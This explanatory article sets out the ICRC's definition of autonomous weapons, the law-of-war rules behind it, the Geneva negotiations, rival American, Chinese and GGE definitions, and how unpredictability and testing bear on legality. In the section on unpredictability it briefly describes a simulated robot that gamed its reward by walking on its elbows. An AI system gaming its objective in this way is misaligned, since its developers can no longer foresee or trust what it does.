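# The Red Cross Definition of Autonomous Weapons and the Limits It Proposes

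## The Red Cross, the law of war and the road to the 2021 position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation, defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. The weapon strikes when sensor readings from its surroundings match a stored description of a target. The person who activated it therefore does not choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where it will strike.

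The ICRC (2021) opened its position paper of 12 May 2021 with this definition and asked states to adopt new, legally binding rules. Some air defence systems on warships already work as the definition describes, and landmines do so crudely. The request therefore concerned existing weapons as well as future ones.

### What the ICRC can and cannot do

The ICRC, founded in 1863, visits prisoners of war, brings relief to civilians and reminds warring parties, mostly in confidence, of their legal duties. Its field is international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties may fight a war and protects people who are not fighting or have stopped. According to the ICRC's *Our mandate and mission*, states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864 on the organization's initiative.

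The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which includes the ICRC and the national societies, make it the ICRC's task to "prepare any development" of IHL. In practice, according to the ICRC (2017), this means asking governments where they might agree and writing draft texts for diplomatic conferences. The ICRC wrote the first drafts of the Geneva Conventions, which states then debated, changed and adopted. The lawyers Dörmann and Maresca call the ICRC the "promoter and guardian" of this law in *The International Committee of the Red Cross and Its Contribution*. But only states adopt treaties, and the ICRC's proposals are not binding.

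### The rules that the argument uses

Most of the rules below appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Many also bind states as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as law.

The first rule, distinction, requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft looks the same from a distance whatever the motive, but a civilian who steals for personal gain keeps protection, while one who steals to help the enemy becomes a lawful target for as long as that participation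 lasts.

An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships, military radars and missiles usually meet this test because they are inherently military, and lawyers call them military objectives by nature. Other objects are civilian and qualify only temporarily. A hotel becomes a military objective by use while troops sleep in it, a bridge by purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hill by location. A civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective by use on that journey and a civilian object again afterwards, although its shape and heat signature have not changed. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, Additional Protocol I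 requires attackers to presume that it is civilian.

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A strike on an ammunition truck beside a market may be unlawful at noon, when the market is crowded, but lawful at midnight. The commander must weigh harm against advantage before the attack and include foreseeable indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power after a strike on a substation. States disagree about how broadly to assess military advantage. Several, including Australia, France and the United Kingdom, measure the advantage of an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for related strikes, such as those on a string of radars in one air-defence system, provided that together they form a finite event with defined limits.

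The duty to take precautions applies before and during an attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the means and methods that spare civilians most, and give a warning when circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if new information shows it would be unlawful. If a drone crew is targeting a military truck and sees a school bus pull up beside it, the crew must reassess the attack and may have to hold its fire. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. A commander cannot fulfil the duty just by issuing instructions in advance.

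Soldiers, too, may not be attacked once they are *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") because they have surrendered, are wounded or sick, or have been captured. A soldier can gain this protection within seconds by laying down a rifle and raising both hands. But states interpret some signs differently. According to the ICRC's 2026 paper, Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate.

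IHL also bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. A bomb hung from a balloon and left to the wind would be a clear example. IHL separately bans indiscriminate attacks, which soldiers can commit even with lawful weapons. A mortar crew breaks this rule if it shells a town blindly because enemy troops may be somewhere inside it. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* treats the ban on such attacks as customary law in both wars between states and civil wars.

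Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state to conduct its own review of a new weapon before fielding it, to determine whether IHL or other international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. An army that buys a missile with target-recognition software must review it, and in the ICRC's view must review it again if an update changes how the missile selects targets.

These rules all call for judgements about a particular place and moment. The ICRC holds that human beings must make those judgements and answer for them, which is why it gives so much weight to whether a person chose the target.

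### How the Geneva talks work

The question reached the United Nations through the Human Rights Council. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns told the council that autonomous weapons might be unacceptable because no adequate system of legal accountability could be devised for them. The talks then moved to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

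The CCW is a framework convention with general provisions. Its bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, five so far, on weapons such as mines and incendiaries, and any party may propose another. States join each protocol individually. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), lists 126 parties to the convention in July 2023 and 109 to Protocol IV, which bans blinding laser weapons. States adopted that protocol in 1995, before anyone had used such a laser in war.

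Decisions need consensus, so a single state can hold up all the others. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin give examples from 2019 in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Almost every state wanted 30 days of meetings over the following two years. Russia alone objected, citing the CCW's finances, and asked for 20. The parties settled on 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021. The same year, the United States insisted that the experts' report not use "human control" as a standalone phrase, and the phrase was removed despite criticism from Brazil and Costa Rica.

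The first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons was informal and took place from 13 to 16 May 2014. *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, an account by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, identifies "meaningful human control" over targeting and attack decisions as the main common ground. After three years of informal discussion, the parties agreed in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which began work in 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is open to all CCW parties, and observer states, international organisations and campaign groups also take part. Its mandate in those years was to explore the subject and agree on possible recommendations, not to negotiate a treaty.

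The GGE's main product before 2021 was a set of eleven Guiding Principles. It agreed ten in 2018 and added one on human–machine interaction in 2019, and the CCW parties adopted the full list that November. The principles can be grouped roughly as follows:

- **Law and responsibility.** IHL applies fully to these weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions on their use, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states must operate them within a responsible chain of command.
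- **Design and review.** Interaction between people and machines should ensure that use complies with the law. States must review new weapons, assess and reduce risks, and consider safeguards against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation.
- **Conduct of the debate.** States should consider how the technology might help them to comply with IHL, should not describe it in human terms and should not hamper peaceful uses. The CCW offers an appropriate forum, one that seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

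None of the eleven defines an autonomous weapon or forbids one, so states with very different aims could agree to them. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that in 2019 many governments wanted a binding treaty, while France and Germany proposed a political declaration. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States considered existing law sufficient. Russia and the United States also argued that autonomy could improve compliance with IHL, for example through greater precision.

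### From first concern to a call for law

The ICRC first voiced its concerns in public in September 2011, at a round table in San Remo, Italy. *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (Kellenberger and Spoerri, 2012) reproduces the speeches that opened and closed it. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, used "automated" for sentry guns and sensor-fused munitions, which detect a type of target and then fire. He reserved "autonomous" for systems that could learn or adapt, and said that nobody had yet turned those into weapons. The ICRC's 2021 definition, by contrast, does not depend on whether a system can learn, and it includes sensor-fused munitions. At the same round table, Philip Spoerri, the ICRC's director for international law, doubted that autonomous weapons would end accountability, since a human must at some point switch them on.

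According to the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022), the Movement called on states in 2013 to consider the humanitarian impact of these weapons. The ICRC held its first expert meeting from 26 to 28 March 2014, with 21 states and 13 independent experts. The ICRC (2014) noted in its report that no internationally agreed definition existed, and it presented the meeting's highlights at the CCW's first meeting on these weapons in May. From 2015 it urged states to agree on international limits. Its second expert meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2016, concentrated on what the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* calls the "critical functions" of a weapon, selecting and attacking targets. This focus shifted the discussion from how intelligent a machine is to which tasks it performs without a person.

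An ethics report followed in April 2018, linking the loss of human agency in decisions to use force, the diffusion of moral responsibility and the loss of human dignity. The ICRC thought these concerns together might rule out using autonomous weapons against people, and might even limit their use against objects where human lives were at risk. In June 2018 it convened specialists in robotics and artificial intelligence to learn from civilian autonomous systems, and the ICRC (2019) submitted the results to the GGE. In June 2020 it published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in which they sought to identify the practical elements of human control. A month later, the ICRC's commentary on the Guiding Principles set out the general types of limit it had in mind, on matters such as targets, duration and supervision.

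Until May 2021, the ICRC had left open whether the limits should take the form of binding law, policy standards or shared military practice. On 12 May it called for binding law, asking states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and to restrict the rest. It added that political declarations and technical standards could usefully complement binding rules.

Peter Maurer, the ICRC's president at the time, gave its reasons in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, a speech at an online briefing for governments. Autonomous weapons were then used mostly far from civilians and against narrow types of target, but military interest was moving towards more kinds of target, larger areas, longer operations and cities. He asked governments to imagine a weapon whose sensors mistake civilian buses for troop transports and which strikes buses over a wide area, with its user unable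 to stop it. He also asked how injured soldiers would be spared if nobody was there to recognise that they were out of the fight. He warned that conflicts could escalate before anyone had time to switch a weapon off. His ethical objection was that an algorithm should not determine who lives or dies.

Maurer argued that new law was needed to clarify how existing rules constrain these weapons and to add to those rules where they fall short, above all on ethics. The need for clarification is less obvious, because the ICRC derives much of what it wants from law already in force, and its 2026 paper says that a rigorous legal review should lead states to many of the same limits. But states review their own weapons and disagree about what the existing rules require, and a treaty would give them a common interpretation. The position paper also warns that, without new rules, military practice could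 over time weaken the protections that people have now.

Maurer said that the decision belonged to states. But Tucker (2021), in *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, reported that experts thought the ICRC's change of position would reshape the international discussion. Tucker also pointed to the organization's unique standing among governments.

Maurer cited the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on exploding bullets and the ban on blinding lasers as precedents. According to the ICRC, those bans worked so well because armies had not yet fielded the weapons, whereas autonomous air defences were already in use at sea in 2021. The precedents fit best for weapons that target people, because the ICRC knew of none in use, apart from anti-personnel mines, when it called for a ban on them. For the autonomous weapons it would still allow, the ICRC modelled its proposed limits on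 those that armed forces already observed.

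## Force triggered by the environment: the definition and its hard cases

The ICRC's 2021 position begins, "Autonomous weapon systems select and apply force to targets without human intervention." The ICRC explains "without human intervention" to mean that once a person has activated the weapon, it "self-initiates or triggers a strike in response to information from the environment" and "on the basis of a generalized 'target profile'", a set of technical indicators that stands in for the target.

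### From activation to strike

Suppose a commander expects enemy tanks on a certain road and sends a munition that can find tanks by itself. The sequence runs as follows:

1. The commander launches the munition, which from then on can strike without further orders.
2. Its sensors take readings of whatever is below, such as heat, shape and movement.
3. Its software compares the readings with a stored profile of a tank.
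4. When the readings match, the munition strikes.

The commander does nothing at the moment of the strike. Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the ICRC, explains in its *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that it is "the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user".

At activation, the commander knows the type of target and the general area, but not which tank the munition will hit, or exactly when or where. With some autonomous weapons, the user knows more. A soldier who buries a mine, for example, knows exactly where it will explode, but not when or under whom. The ICRC allows for this by writing that the user does not know the precise "timing and/or location". Because the user doesn't know these details, the effects are also hard to foresee.

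The ICRC distinguishes autonomous weapons from others by whether a person chooses the specific target. The commander in the example has chosen only a category, tanks, and a machine will find the specific tank it destroys.

A weapon can meet the definition without artificial intelligence or advanced engineering. In its 2026 paper on autonomous weapons and IHL, the ICRC accepts that the technology may be rudimentary and includes weight among the things a sensor can measure, so a spring under a metal plate counts as a sensor.

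### Target profiles

Article 36, a British non-profit that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapon reviews, built its approach to regulation around target profiles. Its paper *Target profiles* (2020), by Richard Moyes, distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply force to a "what". With "where and when" weapons, such as guns, artillery shells and ordinary bombs, the commander judges that the target is at a certain place and sends force there. The intelligence may be wrong, or a computer may help with the aiming, but a person has decided that force should land at that place and time. With a "what" weapon, the person supplies a description, and the time and place of the force depend on when and where something fitting that description appears.

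A target profile can be as crude as a minimum weight. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than about 150. The anti-vehicle mine has the narrower profile because fewer things weigh that much, but it will destroy a farmer's tractor as readily as an army truck. Moyes therefore distinguishes the profile from the "intended target set", the things the user wants to hit.

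More advanced sensors reduce this mismatch without removing it. Some anti-armour munitions respond to a heat pattern, some torpedoes to the sound of a type of engine, and some missile defences to a radar signature. A weapon triggered by the heat of any vehicle engine may be useful in a desert full of enemy armour, but on a road that civilians share it could strike their vehicles. A designer can narrow the target profile, but the weapon may then miss real targets whose readings differ slightly from the stored pattern. If the profile stays wide, the user has to control more strictly where and when the weapon operates.

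In its podcast *Target profiles and labels*, Article 36 calls profiles a simplification of reality and points out that a machine does not recognise a person as a person. It only registers a pattern that its designers have linked with people.

### How the wording has changed

The ICRC's earlier phrase, "critical functions", identified the tasks that mattered but didn't describe how a weapon performs them. The 2021 definition does, and it replaces "attack" with "apply force". "Attack" is a legal term, and lawyers disagree about how to count attacks when one weapon can strike several times. The ICRC has since said that an attack occurs each time the weapon selects and strikes a specific person or object, and that the attack begins when the weapon is activated.

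The ICRC published its paper on IHL in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The summary of the updated version describes weapons that, "once activated", can select and engage targets "without further human intervention", phrasing the ICRC had already used on its website. Read alone, the opening sentence of the 2021 position would exclude every weapon that a person had switched on, and the word "further" fixes this. The body of the 2026 paper keeps the older phrase, without "further", but explains that it refers to the time after activation, so the meaning is the same.

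The small change from "selects" to "can select" could still matter in a treaty, because a weapon that can select targets may never have done so. A gun with an autonomous mode that its owner keeps switched off would fall only under the newer wording.

### Six weapons, one test

A landmine meets the definition. A soldier arms it, its pressure plate is the sensor, and whoever steps on the plate sets it off. If a soldier instead watches the road and detonates the same charge by wire, the soldier chooses the victim, so the charge is not an autonomous weapon.

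The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, also qualifies. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires and checks the result, with no operator input during the engagement. Crews normally supervise such guns and can stop them, which makes them safer but does not mean that the crew chose the target. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives two reasons why operators can foresee what will trigger such defences. They are on the spot and can see the surroundings change, and the target profile is simple and fixed, since it describes projectiles in the sky.

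Loitering munitions circle over an area until they find something to strike. The Israeli Harpy, which targets radars, counts as autonomous because its user knows the kind of target and the area but not which radar it will find. Loitering munitions that send video to an operator who picks the target fall outside the definition.

A missile locked on to a target that its operator chose also falls outside the ICRC's definition. It may steer itself for many kilometres, but the definition does not cover autonomy in navigation or in following a pre-defined target. The missile would meet the definition if it lost its target behind smoke and searched for another of the same type, because nobody would have chosen the new target.

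Sentry guns are harder to classify. Some borders and military bases have remote-controlled guns that detect people and select them as targets by themselves. As far as the ICRC knew in 2021, a user still had to authorise each use of force, which kept the guns outside the definition. But manufacturers had already offered versions that could fire without authorisation. A software upgrade or a change of doctrine would be enough to turn an existing gun into an autonomous weapon, and a malfunction or a hacker could do the same. The ICRC's background paper makes this distinction slightly less clear by including the power to "authorize" among the things that supervisors of autonomous weapons can do, although a weapon that needs a person's approval for each target falls outside the definition.

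Decision-support software, which recommends targets, falls outside the definition because it applies no force. It may give an analyst a list of suspicious buildings, but a person must still decide to bomb one. If the software's choice goes straight to a weapon, the two together count as an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC includes such networks among possible future autonomous weapons. Article 36 (2024) gives the example of an armed drone that strikes a specific target under an operator's control on one day and follows instructions from a separate computer and sensor system on another. Examining the drone alone would not show whether it was part of an autonomous weapon.

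### Rival definitions

The American definition is close to the ICRC's and older. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012, and Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of these weapons to that text. As Sari quotes it, the January 2023 edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can choose and strike targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 text said "human operator", but the 2023 edition defines an operator as a person, so a machine still cannot count as one.

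The directive also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The American and ICRC approaches could classify a weapon differently when the operator selects a group. For example, a missile fired at a column of tanks might choose one of them on arrival. Under the directive, the missile is semi-autonomous if the operator selected the column. Under the ICRC's definition, its classification would depend on whether the operator had picked out those particular tanks or only the road where tanks were likely to be.

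*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the American text within 90 days and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends only tighter wording, arguing that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

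China's criteria are far narrower. In a 2018 position paper for the GGE, it listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China used the same five characteristics to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and treated systems that stay under human control as acceptable. If a weapon must have all five, almost nothing that an army owns or is likely to buy would qualify. A weapon that kills regardless of its target would already be unlawful under the ban on indiscriminate weapons, and few commanders would want one that nobody could stop.

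The GGE took much longer to find a wording. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, wrote that international forums had no agreed definition. The group adopted one by consensus on 4 September 2026, although it called the text a characterisation. Sari quotes the main elements in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The system consists of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together", and it must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". It does so without intervention by a human operator and in a way that "results in loss of life".

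Much of the argument was about the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage". The provisional text of November 2024, reproduced by the Congressional Research Service (2025), used the wording "identify and/or select, and engage". Under that wording, a weapon that selected and engaged a target would qualify no matter who had identified it. "Identify" later disappeared from the draft, and the chair restored it in January 2026. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair added a subparagraph to address concerns that the extra verb would narrow the scope. A few of the observers at the consultation found this inadequate.

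Whether the Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. It counts under the ICRC's definition, and it counts under the American directive because it selects and engages targets after launch. It does not fit China's criteria, because it looks for one type of object instead of killing regardless of the target. The GGE's text is less clear. If the user has loaded the signal of an enemy radar beforehand, a government could argue that a person identified the target and the munition merely found it. The government could add that a strike on an unstaffed radar causes no loss of life, although the word "capable" weakens this argument, since the same munition could hit a radar with a crew. The ICRC's definition avoids both disputes, because it covers force against objects as well as people and depends only on who chose the specific target.

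Sari thinks participants in the debate about verbs have missed the main difficulty. Military target selection is a long process of narrowing down possible targets. Even with an autonomous weapon, people usually do the early part by choosing a category of target and setting its parameters, so neither identification nor selection is fully automatic. Sari would base the definition on how the operator and the system divide the work. The ICRC's short test already partly does this, because it distinguishes choosing a category from choosing a particular target within it.

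The phrase "operating together" replaced "functionally integrated" in earlier drafts, which limited the definition to parts that a weapon needs in order to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, since the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new phrase has the same meaning. Sari doubts this on EJIL: Talk!, because in a modern network the sensor that spots a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one strike to the next. Under the new phrase, sensors and computers that are not weapons might count as parts of one, and states might have to put them through legal review.

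### Is the definition too broad?

The ICRC's definition covers landmines, including the anti-personnel mines that most states have banned because of their harm to civilians, as well as naval guns that hardly anyone objects to. Article 36 notes that some states are probably wary of a wide definition because a later treaty might cover weapons they already have. Several governments prefer to separate "automatic" systems, which they consider more predictable, from "autonomous" ones. Germany proposed an even narrower definition, limited to systems that assess a changing situation without pre-defined goals and reason about how to respond. Moyes takes this to mean weapons that set their own target profiles.

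Supporters of the wide definition reply that it describes a process and does not condemn the weapons that use it. In *A structure for regulating ‘autonomy’ in weapons systems*, Moyes (2019) proposes a broad outer category in which states would prohibit some kinds of weapon and set obligations for the rest. A mine and a Phalanx work by the same process, but a mine can lie unattended for years where anyone might pass, while a Phalanx shoots at missiles over the sea with a crew beside it. Rules can address those differences. A definition limited to futuristic machines would also exclude weapons that armed forces already have experience with, and Article 36 warns that such a definition could shield existing technology from criticism.

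The reply answers the complaint that the category is incoherent, but it does little to reassure wary governments. The ICRC wants legal restrictions on every autonomous weapon that it would not ban. A navy whose guns fall under the definition would therefore take on new obligations, even if it already operates them much as the ICRC recommends. How burdensome those obligations would be depends on what the restrictions require.

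### Approval without judgement

The ICRC's definition treats human intervention as either present or absent. But an operator may approve one target after another within seconds, knowing little beyond what the screen shows. If a sentry gun marks people as targets and its operator presses a button to approve every one, each press counts as human intervention, so the gun stays outside the definition. The result under the short test is less certain, because it is hard to say that an operator who accepts every suggestion has chosen anything.

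Oliverio (2026) reported a warning from a hearing in Washington in September that AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional attack from data collection to the assessment after the strike, including how algorithms scan satellite images and flag twelve sites as potential targets. Airwars maintains that the technology is real, that advanced militaries have used it in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and that human oversight is steadily disappearing. The story makes the mechanism easy to understand, but fiction cannot establish how often real operators approve targets without thinking.

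Some participants in the Geneva debate have argued that decision-support systems raise similar concerns and belong within the GGE's mandate. According to SIPRI, which mentions Israel's reported use of such systems in Gaza, the group's draft characterisation would not cover them. The ICRC also distinguishes them from autonomous weapons, although its *Frequently asked questions* page states that IHL applies to all means and methods of warfare. A commander who approves a recommended target must still do everything feasible to verify it. Existing law therefore covers careless approval, but a treaty limited to weapons that meet the ICRC's definition would add no further rules on it.

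One way to close that gap is Article 36's proposal for separate rules to stop AI-driven systems from serving as the primary basis for decisions about life and death. Article 36 argues that these systems, like autonomous weapons, threaten a legal framework that depends on "morally engaged human decision-making". Another is CSIS's proposal to treat the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system and update the American definition to match. The definition would then cover the software, but it would be harder to say where a weapon ends and ordinary intelligence work begins. The GGE's phrase "operating together" already has this problem.

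A treaty could instead keep the ICRC's definition and set a standard for what counts as human intervention. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on a military education website, suggests that the standard might require users to have control at the point of use, which decisions taken earlier in the process could not replace. Designers may also need to build systems that work at human speed. On that basis, the sentry gun's operator would count as intervening only if they had enough time and information to refuse.

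## Unpredictability and responsibility: from the trigger to the risk

The ICRC bases most of its legal case on the fact that users of autonomous weapons cannot fully foresee what the weapons will do. Under the law of war, attackers are expected to anticipate the effects of their attacks and to answer for them, and the ICRC thinks autonomous weapons make both harder.

### Two sources of unpredictability

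The environment is one source of unpredictability, because the user cannot know beforehand what will match the target profile. The ICRC's 2021 background paper treats this unpredictability as inherent in all autonomous weapons. It increases when a weapon operates for longer, over a wider area or in a more crowded place.

The other source of unpredictability is the weapon's design. Most existing autonomous weapons follow fixed rules. An air defence gun, for example, may fire at any incoming object within a certain range of speeds and on a certain path. Machine-learning software derives its own rules from data, and even its developers may not know what it has learned. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes a simulated six-legged robot. Its developers rewarded it for walking with as little foot contact with the ground as possible, and it learned to flip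 over and walk on its elbows.

Some software also keeps learning after deployment, so the weapon may no longer behave as it did in testing. Swarms are similarly hard to predict because each unit reacts to the others as well as to its surroundings, and the group may behave in ways that nobody programmed.

Predictability differs from reliability, which is how consistently a weapon works as intended. A landmine that explodes whenever something heavy enough presses on it is reliable, and its mechanism is easy to predict, but its user cannot predict who its victims will be. Better engineering can make a weapon more reliable without helping the user predict what it will strike or whether civilians will be nearby.

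### Why the user must consider every possible strike

The ICRC's 2026 paper on autonomous weapons and IHL turns this uncertainty into a legal argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings, not weapons, must apply IHL. Additional Protocol I addresses several of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. An autonomous weapon selects and strikes without its user, so the user can judge whether a strike is lawful only before activating it.
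3. At that point the user does not know which strikes will happen. The user must therefore be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and period of operation.
4. Nobody can do this if the possibilities are endless. The user needs tight limits on the targets, area, duration and surroundings.

Governments disagree about whether only humans can make these judgements. SIPRI's 2021 study of autonomous weapons and IHL reports that some states and experts see the obstacle as technical, and would let a system operate without supervision if it could identify lawful targets accurately and as its user intended. Others maintain that distinction and proportionality require value judgements that nobody can write into software, however advanced. Both groups still expect the user to foresee whether the weapon could have unlawful effects.

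Crews of many existing weapons can often still stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so it is too strong to say that users of these weapons can judge only before activation. The ICRC accepts this and wants effective supervision, but it does not think supervision can replace a sound judgement at the start. Its 2019 paper notes that air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before their operators could intervene, and that operators tend to trust machines too much.

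The ICRC asks users to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, not to be certain about "every possible strike". Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, requires only a "reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects. It adds that IHL requires control over those effects in each attack, but not necessarily direct control of the weapon at every stage.

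### When an attack begins

Many of the relevant rules apply to "attacks", but Additional Protocol I does not specify when an attack starts. The ICRC's view is that it starts at activation, the point after which the weapon needs no further human step to select and strike a target. If a user activates a munition on Monday and it hits a truck on Wednesday, the attack on that truck began on Monday, and the user had to judge its lawfulness then. The longer the gap between activation and strike, the more likely the user's information is out of date.

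The ICRC gives two reasons for treating activation as the start of the attack. The first is that humans must make the legal assessments, and with these weapons they can make them only before activation. The second is that the CCW's amended protocol on mines applies several rules of attack from the moment a soldier places a mine. The protocol is a useful precedent, but the first reason is partly circular, because it assumes that no assessment can take place after activation and then uses that assumption to decide when the attack starts.

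SIPRI's study describes an alternative, in which an attack begins when a person or object comes into direct danger. That might be when the weapon is activated, when it identifies a possible target, or when it selects that target. The United States suggested in 2019 that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack at all. This would leave a gap, because the duties attached to an attack could begin after humans were no longer involved.

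Sari argues that the duty to verify a target cannot end when the weapon is activated. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law and identifying the actual person or object. Nobody can complete the last part until the weapon has found a person or object. Judging proportionality must also wait, because it requires a verified military target.

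If Sari is right, either a person or the machine must finish the check after activation. The ICRC does not accept that a machine can make legal assessments, and a weapon that waits for a person to approve each target is no longer autonomous under the ICRC's definition. Taken strictly, Sari's position and the ICRC's could together rule out even the ship defences that the ICRC tolerates. The ICRC can reply that checking the category and the surroundings in advance is enough over an empty sea, where only missiles match the profile, but this reply is much weaker for a public road.

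The ICRC insists that a person makes the decision to attack by choosing to launch the system, although some supporters of autonomous weapons speak of the system "deciding". *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, an article on these weapons and the law of armed conflict, likewise argues that they remain weapons whatever human qualities people attribute to them. It finds that the law requires a human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, but that the point at which it must happen is an open question.

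### An invented example: civilian trucks

Suppose a weapon searches for military trucks and wrongly matches 1% of the civilian trucks that pass its sensors. If 200 civilian trucks pass during its mission and each match is independent of the others, the chance that it wrongly matches none of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. So the chance of at least one wrongful trigger is about 87%, compared with about 2% if only two trucks pass.

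If 20 civilian trucks pass every hour, the risk rises with time as follows:

| Time active | Civilian trucks | Chance of at least one wrongful trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 2 | 2% |
| 1 hour | 20 | 18% |
| 10 hours | 200 | 87% |

The weapon is equally accurate in every row. A wider search area has the same effect as a longer mission if it covers more roads. Closing the road to civilians would remove this risk even if the software did not improve. The ICRC's proposed limits on duration, area and civilian presence all reduce the number of chances the weapon has to make a mistake.

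A commander who knows the error rate can expect about two mistaken matches among the 200 trucks but cannot know which two. One might be empty on an open road and the other full of people beside a market. The commander cannot verify either target in advance or weigh the harm a particular strike would do.

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, because the same fault can affect many trucks at once. Suppose a certain kind of dust storm makes the weapon mistake every civilian truck for a military one, and such storms occur on 1% of days. The chance of any wrongful trigger falls to 1%, but during a storm the weapon could misidentify all 200 trucks. A cap on the number of strikes would limit the damage from a fault that nobody noticed in time.

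The ICRC considers activating a weapon against military vehicles an indiscriminate attack when civilian vehicles can reasonably be expected to trigger it. An 87% risk of this surely meets that description, but it is much less clear whether a 2% risk does. The ICRC gives no threshold.

### Could testing make a learned system predictable enough?

A manufacturer might hope to solve the problem by lowering the error rate. To keep the risk below 5% with 200 trucks, the weapon could misidentify no more than about one in 3,900. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to run about 11,700 civilian trucks past it without a mistake, which may be achievable, especially in simulation.

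But the result would apply only if the test trucks and conditions resembled those in the war. The ICRC's 2019 paper points out that testers cannot try every possible input or even know what share they have tried. Simulations help only if their makers know which situations matter and can reproduce them accurately. Rare cases are a problem even for self-driving cars, which may need millions or billions of kilometres of testing.

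Testing is even harder when an enemy is trying to fool the weapon. Researchers have made an image recognition system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting small stickers on the stop sign. In war, opponents would constantly look for such tricks, and a weapon's past error rate would be a poor guide to its performance against a new one.

Testing is most convincing when developers lock the software before deployment and the weapon operates in a simple environment, and least convincing when the software learns during an attack. According to the 2026 paper, a weapon that learns this way is likely to be indiscriminate by nature. Changes to how it selects targets would also require a new legal review, which nobody could carry out during a mission.

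The harder case is a system that performs well in tests but whose workings nobody understands. The ICRC's 2024 submission would ban a weapon unless the user can understand, predict and explain how it will function, and can also predict and limit its effects. A well-tested "black box" might meet the requirement on effects but not the one on explanation. A strict reading could therefore ban a weapon that outperformed a simpler, permitted one in every trial.

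Explanation still matters, because a user who does not know what the software relies on cannot tell when conditions have moved outside what the tests covered. Suppose the software has learned to recognise military trucks partly by the mud on them, because the trucks in its training pictures were muddy. It may do well in tests and then fail after rain, when farmers' trucks are muddy too. The ICRC's 2021 wording required that users "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects, which leaves some room for good statistical evidence, though states would have to settle how much.

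Although existing law already bans indiscriminate weapons, the ICRC wants a separate ban on unpredictable ones, mainly for clarity. Users who cannot tell what will trigger their weapon are in effect firing blind, and an express ban would help states identify such weapons. The ICRC also expects support from armed forces, since commanders have their own reasons to want weapons that behave as expected.

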